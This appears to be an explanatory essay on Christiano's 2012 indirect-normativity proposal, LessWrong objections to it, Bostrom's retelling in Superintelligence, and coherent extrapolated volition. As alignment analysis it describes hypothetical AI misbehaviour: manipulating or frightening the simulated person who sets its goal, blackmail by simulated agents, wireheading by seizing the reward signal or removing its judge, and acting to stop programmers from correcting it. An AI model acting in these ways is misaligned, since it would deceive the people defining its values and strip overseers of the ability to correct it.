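An AI could treat the modelled person's output in the same way. Suppose the output is a score from 0 to 1, and the AI is considering a plan that would wipe out humanity. It estimates a 98 per cent chance that she would score the result at 0 and a 2 per cent chance that she would score it at 1, so the plan's expected score is 0.02. If it is confident that she would give at least 0.5 to a future in which people survive and keep their options open, it can reject the plan and leave the harder ethical questions until it has more information.

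This is value learning in Bostrom's sense. The AI could watch people or ask them questions to find out how the modelled person would probably think. Christiano hoped that if people can reason about the outcome of the deliberation, an equally intelligent AI can too. The AI would have to understand roughly what the definition is for.

That hope holds only if the deliberation works for the reasons its designers think it works, an unstated condition that emerged in the LessWrong discussion. If the deliberation led to a good result by a route no one had foreseen, an AI that reasoned as the designers do would predict the wrong output and act on that prediction.

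Another difficulty is that the AI observes real people, while its goal refers to a mathematical object, the shortest program that reproduces a string of data. To treat people's behaviour as evidence about that program, the AI has to assume something that connects the two. It could assume, for example, that a program also generates its surroundings, with shorter programs more probable than longer ones. LessWrong readers knew this assumption as the universal distribution.

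Two possible problems with this came up in the discussion. The AI might not make the assumption, and could then fail to see any connection between its goal and the people around it. Or it might make the assumption and decide that it lives in a simulation run by somebody with perverse motives, which might lead it to draw very different conclusions from everything it observes. The proposed answer was that a properly formulated version of updateless decision theory would avoid both outcomes. Wei Dai had introduced this theory on LessWrong in 2009. In it, an agent regards its choice as the result of a calculation and considers every place where that calculation makes a difference. Nobody had a complete formulation, so the proposed answer depended on future work.

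Another suggestion was to have the AI ask the modelled person which distribution to use, which would extend the proposal's approach from ethics to probability theory. The reply was that the AI needs some working principles before it can ask anything, and that these must be good enough to allow thorough correction later. The programmers therefore still have to answer some questions themselves, though fewer than they would without delegation.

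Christiano came to share part of this concern. Years later, explaining why he had moved to a different definition, he agreed that an AI might be able to acquire power but unable to reason about the abstract 2012 definition. He also had a smaller worry that the modelled person, living in circumstances very unlike any real person's, might reach bad or at least different conclusions.

### How an AI can influence a fixed number

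*Indirect decision theory*, an essay on the website Arbital, defines the utility of a world *w* as how good a person would judge *w* to be after an ideal process of reflection. To compare actions, the AI must also know what to expect "if it does *a*" for each action *a*. Decision theorists disagree about what that phrase means, and the essay argues that people can delegate that question to an AI as well.

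Christiano's 2012 definition was simpler. He told LessWrong readers that the deliberation would probably output a single number, which the AI would try to control, rather than a description of a goal.

The definition's value can depend on what the AI does, even though the definition has no blank for the state of the world and its value is as fixed as the millionth digit of pi. This is possible because the AI is also a program, and the modelled person has a computer powerful enough to simulate it. Suppose she decides to simulate the real world, including the AI, and to output 1 if the future goes well and 0 if it goes badly. The definition's value is then 1 if the AI protects people and 0 if it kills them. An AI that understands this has a reason to protect people, even though it sends no signal to the imaginary room where the person sits.

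Critics in the LessWrong thread based their best argument on the same connection, and Wei Dai was among those who pursued it. If the person's output depends on what the AI does, the AI might act so as to make her choose an output that is easy to maximize. For example, it might adopt a policy that frightens or misleads anyone who simulates it, so that she defines the score as 1 in almost every case. After further thought, the commenter who raised this danger called it a strong argument against indirect normativity, whatever kind of output the person produces.

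Another commenter replied that the AI cannot control a program that takes no input from it. Discussions of AI safety often ask how to keep a dangerous AI from getting out of a box, but here the simulation has to keep the AI from getting in. The simulation should accept no input from the AI and release its result without monitoring what the AI does with it. The people inside should also not run a copy of the AI or any other dangerous program.

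Christiano partly agreed, but answered that once the people in the simulation are powerful enough, they do let the AI in, because that is how they control it. This reply initially confused at least one reader, and participants in the discussion then distinguished two kinds of influence. The AI is supposed to affect the final score, since otherwise it would have no reason to do anything, but not the people who decide how to calculate it.

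The separation is sensible but may be hard to maintain. The people inside the simulation have to think about what the AI would do under different scoring rules to write a good one, so its likely behaviour affects which rule they choose. A participant in the thread therefore thought that Christiano saw the separation as a safety precaution for beginners, which the simulated researchers could relax after they had worked out the theory. So the rule against input blocks direct interference at the start, but the researchers would have to discover for themselves how to consider a manipulative AI later without giving it influence.

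This puts heavy demands on the person the programmers select. One reader pointed out that the scheme would fail with a village fool and asked how anyone could know that a reasonably intelligent person was above the necessary threshold. Even with unlimited time, the person selected could go mad or become more attached to an early mistake. She would also have to know the main dangers from the start, including that of simulating something more intelligent than herself.

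### The argument that cousin_it kept secret

In 2012 cousin_it asked Christiano to share the proposal on LessWrong. The next year, cousin_it announced on the forum that he had found a new argument against it, which he called X but did not explain. He reported that he had just discussed X with Christiano, who agreed that it was serious.

He withheld the details of X because of a forum rule. In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko had described how a future AI might threaten people who knew it could exist and did not help create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject, which readers came to call "Roko's basilisk". Since X was based on basilisks, cousin_it said only that anyone who understood them and Christiano's proposal could work it out in about five minutes. He asked Yudkowsky to reconsider the secrecy, arguing that without it someone might have found X sooner.

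Judging by the replies, X was about blackmail. The modelled person has an unlimited computer and good reason to study powerful AIs. An AI that she simulates, or merely reasons about, might threaten to do something terrible unless she gives it what it wants. If she gives in, the blackmailer chooses the real AI's goal.

Yudkowsky did not believe that Christiano's approach was on the right track, and he thought X was very probably either harmless or something he had thought of years earlier. He accepted that a distant attacker could use blackmail to take over an AI whose designers had not prepared for it. But he argued that the same was true of many other AIs, including those given a goal directly by their designers. He said that nobody yet knew how to describe a stable arrangement in which blackmail does not benefit the blackmailer, and that people at MIRI workshops were working on the problem.

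Yudkowsky's reply weakens X as an objection to Christiano's proposal in particular, because a danger that threatens most designs is a poor reason to reject only one of them. But it does not show that the designs are equally vulnerable. A person who spends ages imagining superintelligent agents probably gives blackmailers more opportunities than an AI that has no need to imagine them. Yudkowsky also gave no separate reason in that reply for thinking the approach mistaken, so readers learned little about why he thought so.

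Another participant defended a variant of the proposal in which a team of emulated researchers does the deliberating. The participant argued that the researchers could notice any problem that people on LessWrong could notice in 2013, and could refuse to bargain with anyone until they understood bargaining. On this view, the only fatal problems inside the simulation are those that nobody could ever solve. The participant was more worried that the real AI outside the simulation, if its programmers gave it a faulty decision theory, might lose to a blackmailer before it had worked out what the researchers wanted.

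That defence works only if the researchers recognize the danger in time. Ordinary philosophical mistakes can be corrected later, but a person who gives in to a threat may lose the chance to correct anything.

### Is the definition neutral about ethics?

In a LessWrong discussion of a different design, *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, a commenter preferred Christiano's proposal because it was more agnostic about meta-ethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true. The programmers do not have to decide whether there are moral facts, whether morality is a matter of preference, or whether the question is confused, because the modelled person might reach any of these conclusions.

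*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, whose author knew the proposal from Bostrom's version, argues instead that the ethical choices remain, hidden in technical decisions. For example, hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, so a model of a good moral thinker should perhaps leave hunger out. But the capacity to suffer is part of what makes people sympathize with one another, so leaving hunger out could damage the person's moral judgement. The modeller could let the person feel hunger and forbid her to make decisions while hungry, but that is also a moral choice.

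This objection applies less directly to the 2012 definition than to a model built by hand. In the shortest-program step, programmers don't have to decide whether to include hunger, because the program has to reproduce whatever effects hunger had on the record. But when they design the environment, they do have to decide whether the person in it ever needs to eat. They also have to decide how long she deliberates, and the blogger doubts that anybody's intuitions about that are as good as our intuitions about right and wrong. Her views might settle given enough time, which would make the exact length unimportant, but whether they settle could depend on the rest of the set-up.

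The choice of person is the most visible of these decisions. Even a perfect model shows only what one person would come to believe, which doesn't establish that everyone else should live by her conclusions. Christiano suggests simulating many people and looking for a consensus, and acknowledges that this moves the proposal towards CEV. It would then need the rules for combining people's wishes that it had avoided.

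How much such choices matter depends on where reflection leads. If any patient thinker would eventually recognize the best values, then different people in different rooms will reach them. If there are several places where a thinker might reasonably stop, small differences in the set-up could determine the result. The blogger thinks the first possibility is too uncertain to bet the future on. Even a close approximation to the right utility function might be dangerous, because an AI that maximizes it may produce a world to which the two functions assign very different values.

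A partial answer to this last point is that a person in the simulation does not have to write down a complete theory of value. She could define the goal indirectly again, for instance by having the AI protect people and consult them on important decisions. A slightly inaccurate model of her would probably make much the same request, whereas a slightly inaccurate list of values might leave out something essential. This answer assumes that she is cautious enough to choose such a goal, and nothing in the definition requires her to.

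## How the book retells the simulated-deliberation scheme

Bostrom describes Christiano's proposal in Box 12 of *Superintelligence* (pages 198–200 of the first edition). He titled the box "Two recent (half-baked) ideas" and put an idea of his own first, so Christiano's gets little more than a page. Bostrom warns that the proposal involves "arcane considerations" and says he will only gesture at its main elements.

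Bostrom shortens the scheme but keeps its outline. His version includes the exact description of one brain, the imaginary environment containing a computer with unlimited power, and the goal defined by what the brain would output there. He also keeps the point that the AI would work from estimates of that output.

Bostrom gives Christiano most credit for how the scheme describes the brain. The obvious method is whole brain emulation, but the technology may not arrive in time. The "key innovation" (p. 200) is to define the model of the brain as the simplest one that accounts for brain imaging and other data about the person, so the scheme doesn't need a working emulation.

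Bostrom suggests that gigabytes of data might be enough. That is probably far too little, because a brain model is roughly 10^15 bits, or 125,000 gigabytes. But the argument does not depend on the figure, because the designers could collect more data.

| Part of the scheme | Christiano, 2012 | Bostrom, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A large record of one person | Brain imaging and other measurements of one person |
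| Model of the person | The shortest program that reproduces the record | The simplest mathematical model that fits the data |
| Environment | A safe place to think, with an unlimited computer | For example, a virtual room with a terminal for an unlimited computer |
| Output | Probably a single number | A utility function |
| Author's assessment | Not an adequate solution | Half-baked, but worth exploring |

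Bostrom mentions neither Christiano's "not terrible" standard nor his warning against running an AI with this goal, although "half-baked" gives a similar impression.

More seriously, Bostrom omits two hazards that Christiano had raised in December 2011. The simplest model that fits the data might be a program that describes the whole universe, or a powerful agent that simulates the person. Bostrom writes that if the designers collect enough data, the simplest model that fits "might" be an emulation of the person. That wording allows for both hazards, but because the sentence starts with the condition that there is enough data, a reader will probably think the doubt is about the amount, and more data would not remove either hazard.

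### The formula in Box 10

Bostrom presents Christiano's scheme as a way to fill a gap in a formula he gives a few pages earlier, in Box 10 (pages 194 to 196). He builds up to the formula by describing two simpler agents and explaining what is wrong with each.

A reinforcement learner receives a reward with each observation and chooses the actions that it expects to bring the most total reward. If it became intelligent enough, it could take control of the reward signal and set it to the maximum, which is known as wireheading. Having one part of the program judge another does not prevent this, because the judged part can alter or remove the judge. Bostrom compares this to a dictator who dissolves parliament and nationalizes the press.

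The next agent, an observation-utility maximizer, has a utility function that scores its lifetime history of actions and observations. The function could give low scores to histories in which the agent deceives itself. But writing such a function seems forbiddingly difficult to Bostrom.

The third agent, the value learner, does not need a finished utility function. The conference paper *Learning what to value* (Dewey, 2011) proposed an agent that considers many possible utility functions and weights each by its probability. LessWrong's *Value learning* page likens this agent to AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. According to the page, Dewey rejected simple reinforcement learning because an agent that maximizes a particular reward may drift away from what its designers value.

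Bostrom names Dewey as his main source in a note on page 291 and reproduces his formula in another. Dewey's utility functions score the agent's history of actions and observations, whereas Bostrom's score possible worlds. With *E* for the AI's evidence and *a* for an action, the expected value of the action in Bostrom's version is:

Σ over worlds *w* of P(*w* | *E*, *a*) × [ Σ over utility functions *U* of *U*(*w*) × P(V(*U*) | *w*) ]

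V is the value criterion, the condition that a utility function must meet to count as the right one, and V(*U*) is the statement that *U* meets it. To find the value of an action, the AI takes each possible world in turn. It multiplies the score each utility function gives that world by the probability that the function is the right one, then adds the results to get a single score for the world. The AI then uses these scores in place of a finished utility function to calculate each action's expected utility in the usual way. Bostrom acknowledges that no real machine could go through all possible worlds, so an actual AI would have to approximate.

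In Dewey's formula, as Bostrom reproduces it, the probability is assigned to the utility function itself. Bostrom changed this because, as he explains on page 293, a utility function is a rule, so it is neither true nor false until someone makes a claim about it, such as that it describes a certain person's preferences. The formula changes only slightly, but it now has a separate place for a definition of the right values, and Christiano's scheme supplies one.

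In a small example of how the formula works, an AI looks after a stretch of woodland, and a letter in a sealed envelope describes what it should value. There are two possible worlds, one where the land becomes farmland and one where it stays woodland. There are also two candidate utility functions, one that values food and one that values wild nature. The AI thinks it 70 per cent likely that the letter describes the food function.

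| World | Food function | Nature function | Score if food is 70% likely | Score if food is 40% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | 10 | 0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Woodland | 4 | 8 | 5.2 | 6.4 |

Clearing the trees gives a 90 per cent chance of farmland, and leaving them gives a 90 per cent chance of woodland. Clearing is worth 0.9 × 7.0 + 0.1 × 5.2 = 6.82, and leaving them is worth 0.1 × 7.0 + 0.9 × 5.2 = 5.38, so the AI clears them. If it first reads some other letters by the same author, which are mostly about birds, and lowers its estimate for the food function to 40 per cent, clearing is worth 4.24 and leaving the trees is worth 6.16, so the AI leaves them.

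The result also depends on the scale of the numbers. Multiplying the nature function's scores by ten would give woodland a score of 26.8 even with food 70 per cent likely, and the AI would keep the trees for the sake of a value it thought it probably did not have. Bostrom says in a note that the utility functions have to be comparable, and that it is not always obvious how to express a moral theory in comparable numbers.

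### Christiano's definition as the value criterion

Bostrom says that the modelled person's output, *U*, could serve as the value criterion, V. This is slightly loose, because in his own formula V is a condition and *U* is a utility function that meets it. He does not write out the substitution, but strictly, replacing V with Christiano's definition makes V(*U*) the statement that *U* is what the modelled person would output at the end of her deliberation.

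This changes the kind of thing the AI is uncertain about. What a letter says is a fact about the world that could have been different. Christiano's definition contains the recorded data as a fixed string of ones and zeros and does not refer to any physical object, so its result is a mathematical fact. If V(*U*) is true in one possible world, it is true in all of them. An AI that thinks food 70 per cent likely is then like someone with a hunch about the answer to a long calculation they haven't finished.

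One advantage of such a criterion is that the AI cannot tamper with it. In the woodland example, suppose the AI is certain that the letter was written as a request for wild nature, but that in the farmland world somebody has since changed it to a request for food. If the criterion is "whatever the letter says", the food function is correct in the farmland world, which scores 10, while woodland, where the letter is unchanged, scores 8. Clearing the land now has an expected value of 9.8, against 8.2 for leaving it, so the AI clears it, against the wishes of the letter's author. On page 193, Bostrom fixes this by having the goal refer to the letter at a particular time. Farmland then scores 0, and leaving the trees has an expected value of 7.2, against 0.8 for clearing them. Christiano's definition does not need this fix because there is no letter to rewrite. Bostrom does not mention this advantage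 in Box 12, though it is a good reason to prefer the scheme to a letter in an envelope.

Under Christiano's definition, however, the formula no longer explains how the AI learns. With an envelope, the AI can use evidence to work out which world it is probably in, and therefore what the letter probably says. With Christiano's definition, the right answer is the same in every possible world, so learning which world is real does not help the AI find it. Standard probability theory also gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1 and every mathematical falsehood a probability of 0, so it does not allow an estimate of 70 per cent. An AI that followed the theory perfectly would already know what the modelled person would conclude, but a real AI would need some other way to form reasonable beliefs about calculations it could not finish.

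On page 293, Bostrom lists uncertainty about "logical impossibilities" as an unsolved problem in giving an AI probabilities of any kind, but he does not connect it with Christiano's scheme, where it is the main source of uncertainty. In Box 12 he says that the AI could use "various heuristics" to judge what the definition implies. In a note on page 294 he adds that the AI, like us, could reason about the definition, perhaps by looking at its surroundings. Christiano had expressed the same hope on LessWrong, where participants in the discussion identified the assumptions behind it, which the book omits.

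### A number or a function

In the LessWrong discussion, the deliberation produced a single number that the AI tried to maximize, but in the book it produces a utility function. Bostrom's formula requires a function because the AI has to look up *U*(*w*), the score for a particular world.

The formula would be shorter with a single number. The AI would choose the action after which it expected the number to be highest, without scoring any worlds. If it expected 0.8 after leaving the woodland alone and 0.3 after clearing it, it would leave the woodland alone. But the AI would have to understand how its actions could affect a mathematical constant. That understanding depends on the modelled person simulating the AI and on an unfinished decision theory.

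Bostrom's version is easier to follow. The modelled person decides how good each possible world is, and the AI affects which world comes about, as any agent does. This is probably the greatest improvement in the retelling. The AI might still manipulate the person who writes the function, since she may think about the AI before she answers.

The function also has a drawback, because somebody has to specify its possible inputs and the form in which the AI will present them. A LessWrong reader had praised the single number for avoiding this question. Bostrom explains the difficulty in a long note on page 292. If nineteenth-century scientists had tried to list all possible worlds based on their physics, he writes, they would probably have left out curved space and the many-worlds version of quantum theory. People today may be overlooking similar possibilities. The modelled person has unlimited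 time to think of them, but her function must also work with a particular AI's picture of the world, whose form may be unknown when the designers write the definition.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post by a reader who knew the scheme from the book, also objects to the function, but for a different reason. It points out that the search for a utility function assumes consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best results. Its author is a consequentialist, but suspects that people choose this theory for AI because it is the easiest one to teach to a computer, and so change ethics to suit the technology. The objection is weakened by the fact that a possible world can include everything the AI does along the way. A modelled person who thought lying was wrong in itself could give low scores to worlds in which the AI lies. She would still have to choose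 those scores, though, and someone who believes that certain acts are simply forbidden may not accept that any number is the right one.

It is unclear whether Bostrom made the change deliberately. Christiano had used the term "utility function" for a calculation that takes no input and returns one value. A participant in the LessWrong discussion warned that outsiders would misunderstand this, because they would expect a rule that gives a value to each state of the world. Bostrom may have read the term in that ordinary sense, or he may have adapted the scheme to suit his formula. He does not mention in Box 12 that there had been another version.

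### The Hail Mary approach

The other half-baked idea, on pages 198 and 199, is Bostrom's own. He called it the "Hail Mary", after the long pass an American football team throws in desperation when time has almost run out. The hope is that other civilizations in the universe have successfully built, or will build, superintelligences with values close to ours. People would build their AI to do what those superintelligences would want.

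Without having to contact anyone, the AI would estimate how the development of superintelligence tends to turn out elsewhere and what goals the resulting machines have. It would then try to satisfy those possible goals in proportion to their probability. The estimates should improve as the AI becomes more intelligent.

It is hard to write a goal that refers to alien superintelligences before anyone knows how the AI will represent the world. Bostrom imagines a piece of code that searches the AI's world model for anything with the structure of a superintelligence and extracts its preferences. In a note on page 293, he suggests that the AI could do this by imagining a window popping up in the alien machine's field of vision, displaying the AI's own source code and asking for instructions in a convenient format. The AI would then read off the answer it predicted the alien would give.

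Bostrom considers two alternatives in the next note. The AI could copy whatever physical structures superintelligent civilizations tend to build. It would then need a measure of how alike two objects are, and a crude physical measure might rate a brain as more similar to a Camembert cheese than to a computer running an emulation of that brain. Or the AI could look for beacons, simple messages about utility functions that friendly alien machines might send out to help civilizations like ours. He thinks beacons might be more feasible.

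The designers could also be selective about whom to obey. They might trust superintelligences that began as brain emulations, or that developed slowly and under control, more than those that emerged from a process resembling evolution. Considering origins would also keep a superintelligence from gaining influence by making many copies of itself. The approach still depends on suitable aliens existing, and Bostrom notes that it would fail if every civilization relied on it, because somebody has to solve the problem without it. He recommends studying it as a fallback in case no better solution is ready in time. He developed it further in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (December 2014).

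Bostrom groups the two proposals because each defines the value criterion by what he calls a "trick" instead of by laborious construction. In both, the AI is to follow the wishes of a mind that it will never meet and has to reason about. He sees an advantage in Christiano's scheme because it does not assume that other superintelligences exist to imitate. The scheme also lets people choose whose brain to record, while they have no control over which aliens exist.

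The Hail Mary criterion and Christiano's criterion differ in the formula in a way that Bostrom does not discuss. Which superintelligences exist is a fact about the universe, so the Hail Mary criterion can pick out different utility functions in different worlds, and astronomical evidence could help the AI learn what to value. The AI would learn nothing about Christiano's criterion from such evidence, but it would not have to find the modelled person in its picture of the world, because the definition already specifies her. The problem of unknown representations returns only when she has to score worlds, and it might not return at all in the single-number version.

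Pairing Christiano's scheme with the Hail Mary approach also affects how readers see it. Bostrom explicitly calls the Hail Mary approach a fallback. He does not say this of Christiano's scheme, but he introduces it as "like the Hail Mary" and praises it for not depending on emulation technology that might come too late. This presentation reflects Christiano's sense of urgency better than his wish for a goal precise enough to criticize step by step. Readers who have just been asked to imagine windows popping up in front of aliens may not think to check the next idea for a faulty step.

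### What the notes leave out

Objections to Christiano's proposal had been on LessWrong for about two years when the book was published, but Bostrom mentions none of them in the notes to Box 12. He gives the Hail Mary approach four notes, which contain two alternative designs and several reasons why the approach might fail. Christiano's scheme gets two notes. One gives his name and the year of the post, and the other explains that the AI only has to reason about the simplest model of the person, not find it.

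In that second note, Bostrom answers an objection without mentioning that anyone had raised it. A LessWrong reader had called it superficial to leave the problem to nonexistent people running on nonexistent computers, and compared the plan to fixing global warming by building a city on the moon to work on it. Defenders replied that nobody would have to run the simulation, because an AI with weak hardware could start by estimating the result. Bostrom gives much the same explanation.

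Another worry on LessWrong was that estimates might not be enough in practice, and that an AI determined to get the exact answer might turn the whole universe into computers to calculate it. Bostrom replies to a similar worry on page 193, in his general account of value learning. An AI that thinks its unknown goal probably has to do with human welfare would not begin by turning the planet into computers, since that would kill everyone and might make the goal impossible to achieve. The reply also applies to Christiano's scheme, as long as the AI's first guesses about the modelled person are sensible. In another note, on page 293, Bostrom lists this condition as an open problem for value learning. The AI must have sensible enough beliefs before it can stop the programmers from correcting it.

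Bostrom says almost nothing about who should do the deliberating, a question LessWrong readers had raised. On page 200 he refers to a "suitably prepared" human but doesn't say what the preparation would consist of. He also doesn't mention blackmail or the danger that the AI might influence the person who sets its goal. He may have counted these among the arcane considerations, and a box of this length could not have explained them all. But he found room for several sentences about his own idea, and one would have been enough to tell readers that there were known objections.

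In Table 12, which lists the techniques for loading values, Bostrom describes value learning as potentially promising and says that proposals like the Hail Mary approach and "Paul Christiano's construction" are also worth exploring, along with "other such shortcuts" (p. 208). He calls reinforcement learning unpromising. But he describes institution design, in which many artificial minds supervise one another, in almost the same terms as Christiano's scheme, and he thinks that giving an AI a simple temporary goal and replacing it later may have considerable promise. He therefore treats Christiano's scheme as worth investigating but doesn't rank it above most of the other techniques.

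### From chapter 13's question to chapter 12's

Christiano called his post a formalization of indirect normativity. Bostrom introduces that term earlier, on page 141, but does not use it in Box 12. He treats the scheme as a way of loading values into a machine, the subject of chapter 12, and remarks in passing that it foreshadows coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which he discusses in chapter 13. The book links the scheme to indirect normativity only in its bibliography, on page 309, where the title of Christiano's post begins "Indirect Normativity".

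Bostrom had a reason for this arrangement. On page 192 he says that a value learner needs a criterion that at least implicitly picks out suitable values, and the formula in Box 10 shows where that criterion would go. Christiano's criterion is one of the few in the book that come close to mathematics. In chapter 12, readers can compare it with other technical methods and see which part of the problem it would solve. CEV would be harder to treat this way because, as Bostrom says on page 211, Yudkowsky did not offer his definition as a blueprint.

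But value learning does not have to be indirect normativity. Whoever wrote the letter in the envelope has already decided what the AI should value, and the AI only has to find out what that is. If they wrote that pleasure is all that matters, a perfect value learner will act on it even if that is a moral mistake. In Christiano's scheme, the modelled person is supposed to work out what is valuable, and may reach conclusions that would surprise the people who chose her. The scheme in Box 12 therefore fits Bostrom's definition of indirect normativity, on page 211, as well as CEV does.

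Because the scheme is in chapter 12, Bostrom does not raise the questions about it that he raises about CEV in chapter 13, such as whether a few programmers would be deciding the future for everyone else. That question is more pressing for Christiano's version, which may rely on a single person. Box 12 refers to "a selected human" but does not say who would select that person.

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on indirect normativity, last edited in 2022, departs from Bostrom's arrangement. In it, the user Pablo lists Christiano's post next to chapter 13 of the book and does not mention chapter 12. This returns the post to the category Christiano chose, but Bostrom's account of the scheme is in chapter 12.

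The division between the chapters causes the most trouble at the end of the section on value learning. On page 201, Bostrom says that every method still faces the question of what to write in the envelope, which he leaves for chapter 13. Designers who used Christiano's scheme would already have answered it by writing that the AI should value whatever one particular person would decide on after thinking for as long as she needed.

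## Coherent extrapolated volition in chapter 13

Bostrom begins chapter 13 by assuming that programmers can give a superintelligence any final goal, and asks which one they should choose. If the machine gained a large enough lead over its rivals, that choice would decide humanity's future (p. 209). He proposes a general method, indirect normativity, and calls coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) its "main prototype" (p. 212). He kept the definition of CEV from Yudkowsky's 2004 web document but changed much of the surrounding material.

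### Why leave the choice to a machine?

Bostrom starts the argument by claiming that most philosophers must be wrong about ethics (p. 210), and he supports this with survey figures in a note on page 295. Of the philosophers who responded, 25.9 per cent accepted or leaned towards deontology, which judges actions by duties and rules, 23.6 per cent favoured consequentialism, and 18.2 per cent favoured virtue ethics, which starts from good character. These figures fall slightly short of showing that most philosophers are wrong. If deontology is right, 41.8 per cent of respondents chose one of the other two theories, and the remaining 32.3 per cent may include people with no settled view. But the argument only requires that most philosophers have not accepted the right theory, which is true whichever of the three is right.

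Even designers who agreed on a moral theory would still have to settle its details. Bostrom asks eight questions that a hedonist, who believes that only pleasure is good and only pain is bad, would have to answer. They include whether pleasures can cancel out pains and how to add up pleasure in an infinite population. A designer with an independent 80 per cent chance of answering each question correctly would get all eight right only about 17 per cent of the time. Bostrom thinks a single wrong answer could be catastrophic, because the machine would keep it permanently, along with any moral errors our generation has not yet noticed.

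Bostrom therefore wants the superintelligence to do some of the choosing, citing what he calls the principle of epistemic deference (p. 211). Under this principle, we should defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely than ours to be true on most topics. In a note on page 295, he makes an exception for topics on which we know better, such as what we are thinking at this moment if the machine cannot scan our brains.

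### Does intelligence improve moral judgement?

The weakest step is from intelligence to moral insight. A machine that is better at physics will probably have truer beliefs about physics, because experiments reveal its mistakes. It is unclear what would reveal mistakes in ethics. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom made this step conditional on ethics being a matter of good reasoning. The 2014 principle has only the qualification "probably, on most topics", which leaves open whether ethics is one of them.

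Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, describes why people expect intelligence and morality to go together. Intelligent people tend to reason and learn better, and this should apply to morality too. Dung repeats an observation by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. This is poor evidence about machines because the scientists had human emotions and upbringings. Many of those who left Germany, including Einstein, were also Jewish and had reason to leave regardless of their intelligence.

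Dung's own argument is that a machine judges any change of goal by the goal it already has. A machine whose goal has nothing to do with morality will therefore usually have no reason to adopt a moral one, even if it knows what is right. Indirect normativity avoids this problem if the programmers succeed in making the search for the right values part of the AI's goal from the start.

A mistake in how the AI forms beliefs is harder to deal with. On page 224, Bostrom warns that an AI could reason well enough to be powerful and still be badly wrong about something crucial. For example, if its designers gave zero probability to an infinite universe, no astronomical evidence would change its mind. People should not defer to such a superintelligence, at least on that subject, and the same could easily be true of ethics. Bostrom does not connect this warning with the principle he stated thirteen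 pages earlier.

The principle supports CEV more strongly than it supports a goal that refers directly to morality. CEV depends on what people would want under certain conditions, which is a hypothetical question about human psychology. A better psychologist should answer it better even if there are no moral truths. But the programmers must decide which conditions are the right ones before there is a superintelligence to defer to.

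### What Bostrom changed

On page 212, Bostrom compares CEV to ideal observer theories, which explain "good" or "right" by what a perfectly informed, clear-thinking and impartial observer would judge. Muehlhauser and Helm had already placed CEV among related theories in 2012, and in a note on page 295 Bostrom mentions some of the same philosophers, along with Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls. He does not discuss a limit of the comparison, which is that an ideal observer is impartial by definition, while CEV starts from real people, who might still be selfish after extrapolation. Yudkowsky accepted that possibility.

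Bostrom also separates CEV from any claim about what morality is. He says one can support it as a useful approximation to whatever is valuable, or for reasons unrelated to ethics. Yudkowsky had been less clear. In one passage he says that all he can do is take the answer he would give if he knew more and had grown up further with everyone else, and "call it the right answer". In another he says that a CEV has "no moral authority" and that he would have no obligation to change his mind to agree with it. Arbital later put the two ideas on separate pages, with *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* covering a theory of what "right" means and the other page covering a proposal about what to build. Bostrom needs the separation because he goes on to compare CEV with an AI that does what is right, and the two would differ little if "right" meant what our extrapolated selves would want.

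Bostrom's account is out of date in one respect. He attributes to Yudkowsky the rule that the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about (p. 212), but doesn't mention that Yudkowsky had demoted the rule to an optional feature in the same document.

Bostrom also answers two objections to CEV. One is that not even a superintelligence could find out what humanity would want under conditions that never occur. Bostrom replies that we can already make sensible guesses, for example that people would rather have rich and happy lives than sit on stools in a dark room in pain (p. 213). The other is that blending everyone's values would be like mixing everyone's favourite dishes. He answers that CEV acts only where people's wishes agree. People with different tastes can agree that food should not be poisonous, and the AI could prevent poisoning while letting them cook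 what they like.

### Seven arguments, regrouped

Yudkowsky gave seven arguments for CEV. Bostrom treats three of them as versions of one point, that nobody can write a list of rules for a superintelligence without unintended results (pp. 213–214). Two of the three are headed "Defend humans, the future of humankind, and humane nature" and "Help people". The other is that people should not have to regret the programmers' choices for ever.

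The point is faithful to the original. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine that human psychology has 245 components and that a programmer copies rough versions of the first ten. The AI would then ignore the other 235, and might keep people safe by taking away their liberty. But "Help people" fits the group badly, because Yudkowsky does not mention rules under that heading. He argues only that he wants to leave the world better than he found it.

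Bostrom keeps the other four as separate requirements that any good proposal should meet.

"Encapsulate moral growth" requires the AI to leave room for people's values to improve. Yudkowsky wondered which ordinary practices might one day look the way slavery does now, and gave keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school as possible examples.

"Avoid hijacking the destiny of humankind" requires the programmers to claim no more influence over the future than anyone else. Bostrom admits that they cannot avoid responsibility altogether, since even abandoning the project would affect everyone. Choosing CEV would at least share their influence with the rest of humanity (p. 214).

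CEV was meant to "avoid creating a motive for modern-day humans to fight over the initial dynamic", which requires a goal that rival groups could accept. In Bostrom's example, a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist both support CEV, because each is sure that people who knew more and thought more clearly would agree with them (p. 215). Yudkowsky's thought experiment about al-Qaeda programmers had called for restraint, but Bostrom's two supporters need only be confident that they are right. At least one of them is mistaken, so they might stop supporting CEV if they saw the result. Yudkowsky saw this danger too, and did not want his imaginary terrorists to find out that everyone would end up an atheist, in case they were tempted to interfere. His Last Judge, who inspects the outcome before the AI acts, might therefore restart the fight over the initial dynamic. Bostrom leaves the judge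 out of his account of CEV and mentions the idea in a note on page 299.

The goal "Keep humankind ultimately in charge of its own destiny" requires that people not be permanently supervised unless they would want to be. Bostrom imagines an AI that acts as a safety net, or that enforces a few rules in the background like a law of nature. Yudkowsky had expected a gradual change to direct voting as people's decisions came closer to what they would want on reflection.

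Bostrom then shows that CEV meets these requirements only in part, because someone must decide whose wishes count (pp. 216–217). He asks whether to include fetuses, the dead, future people, animals and digital minds, and suggests starting with all living adults and letting them decide whether to include anyone else. The danger is that a minority could block protection for those left out. If most people would want to protect digital minds but a sizeable minority strongly objected, their wishes would not cohere and the AI would do nothing. Groups might also fight over CEV, either to keep others out or because they did not trust a rival's version to work.

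### Doing what is right, permissible or meant

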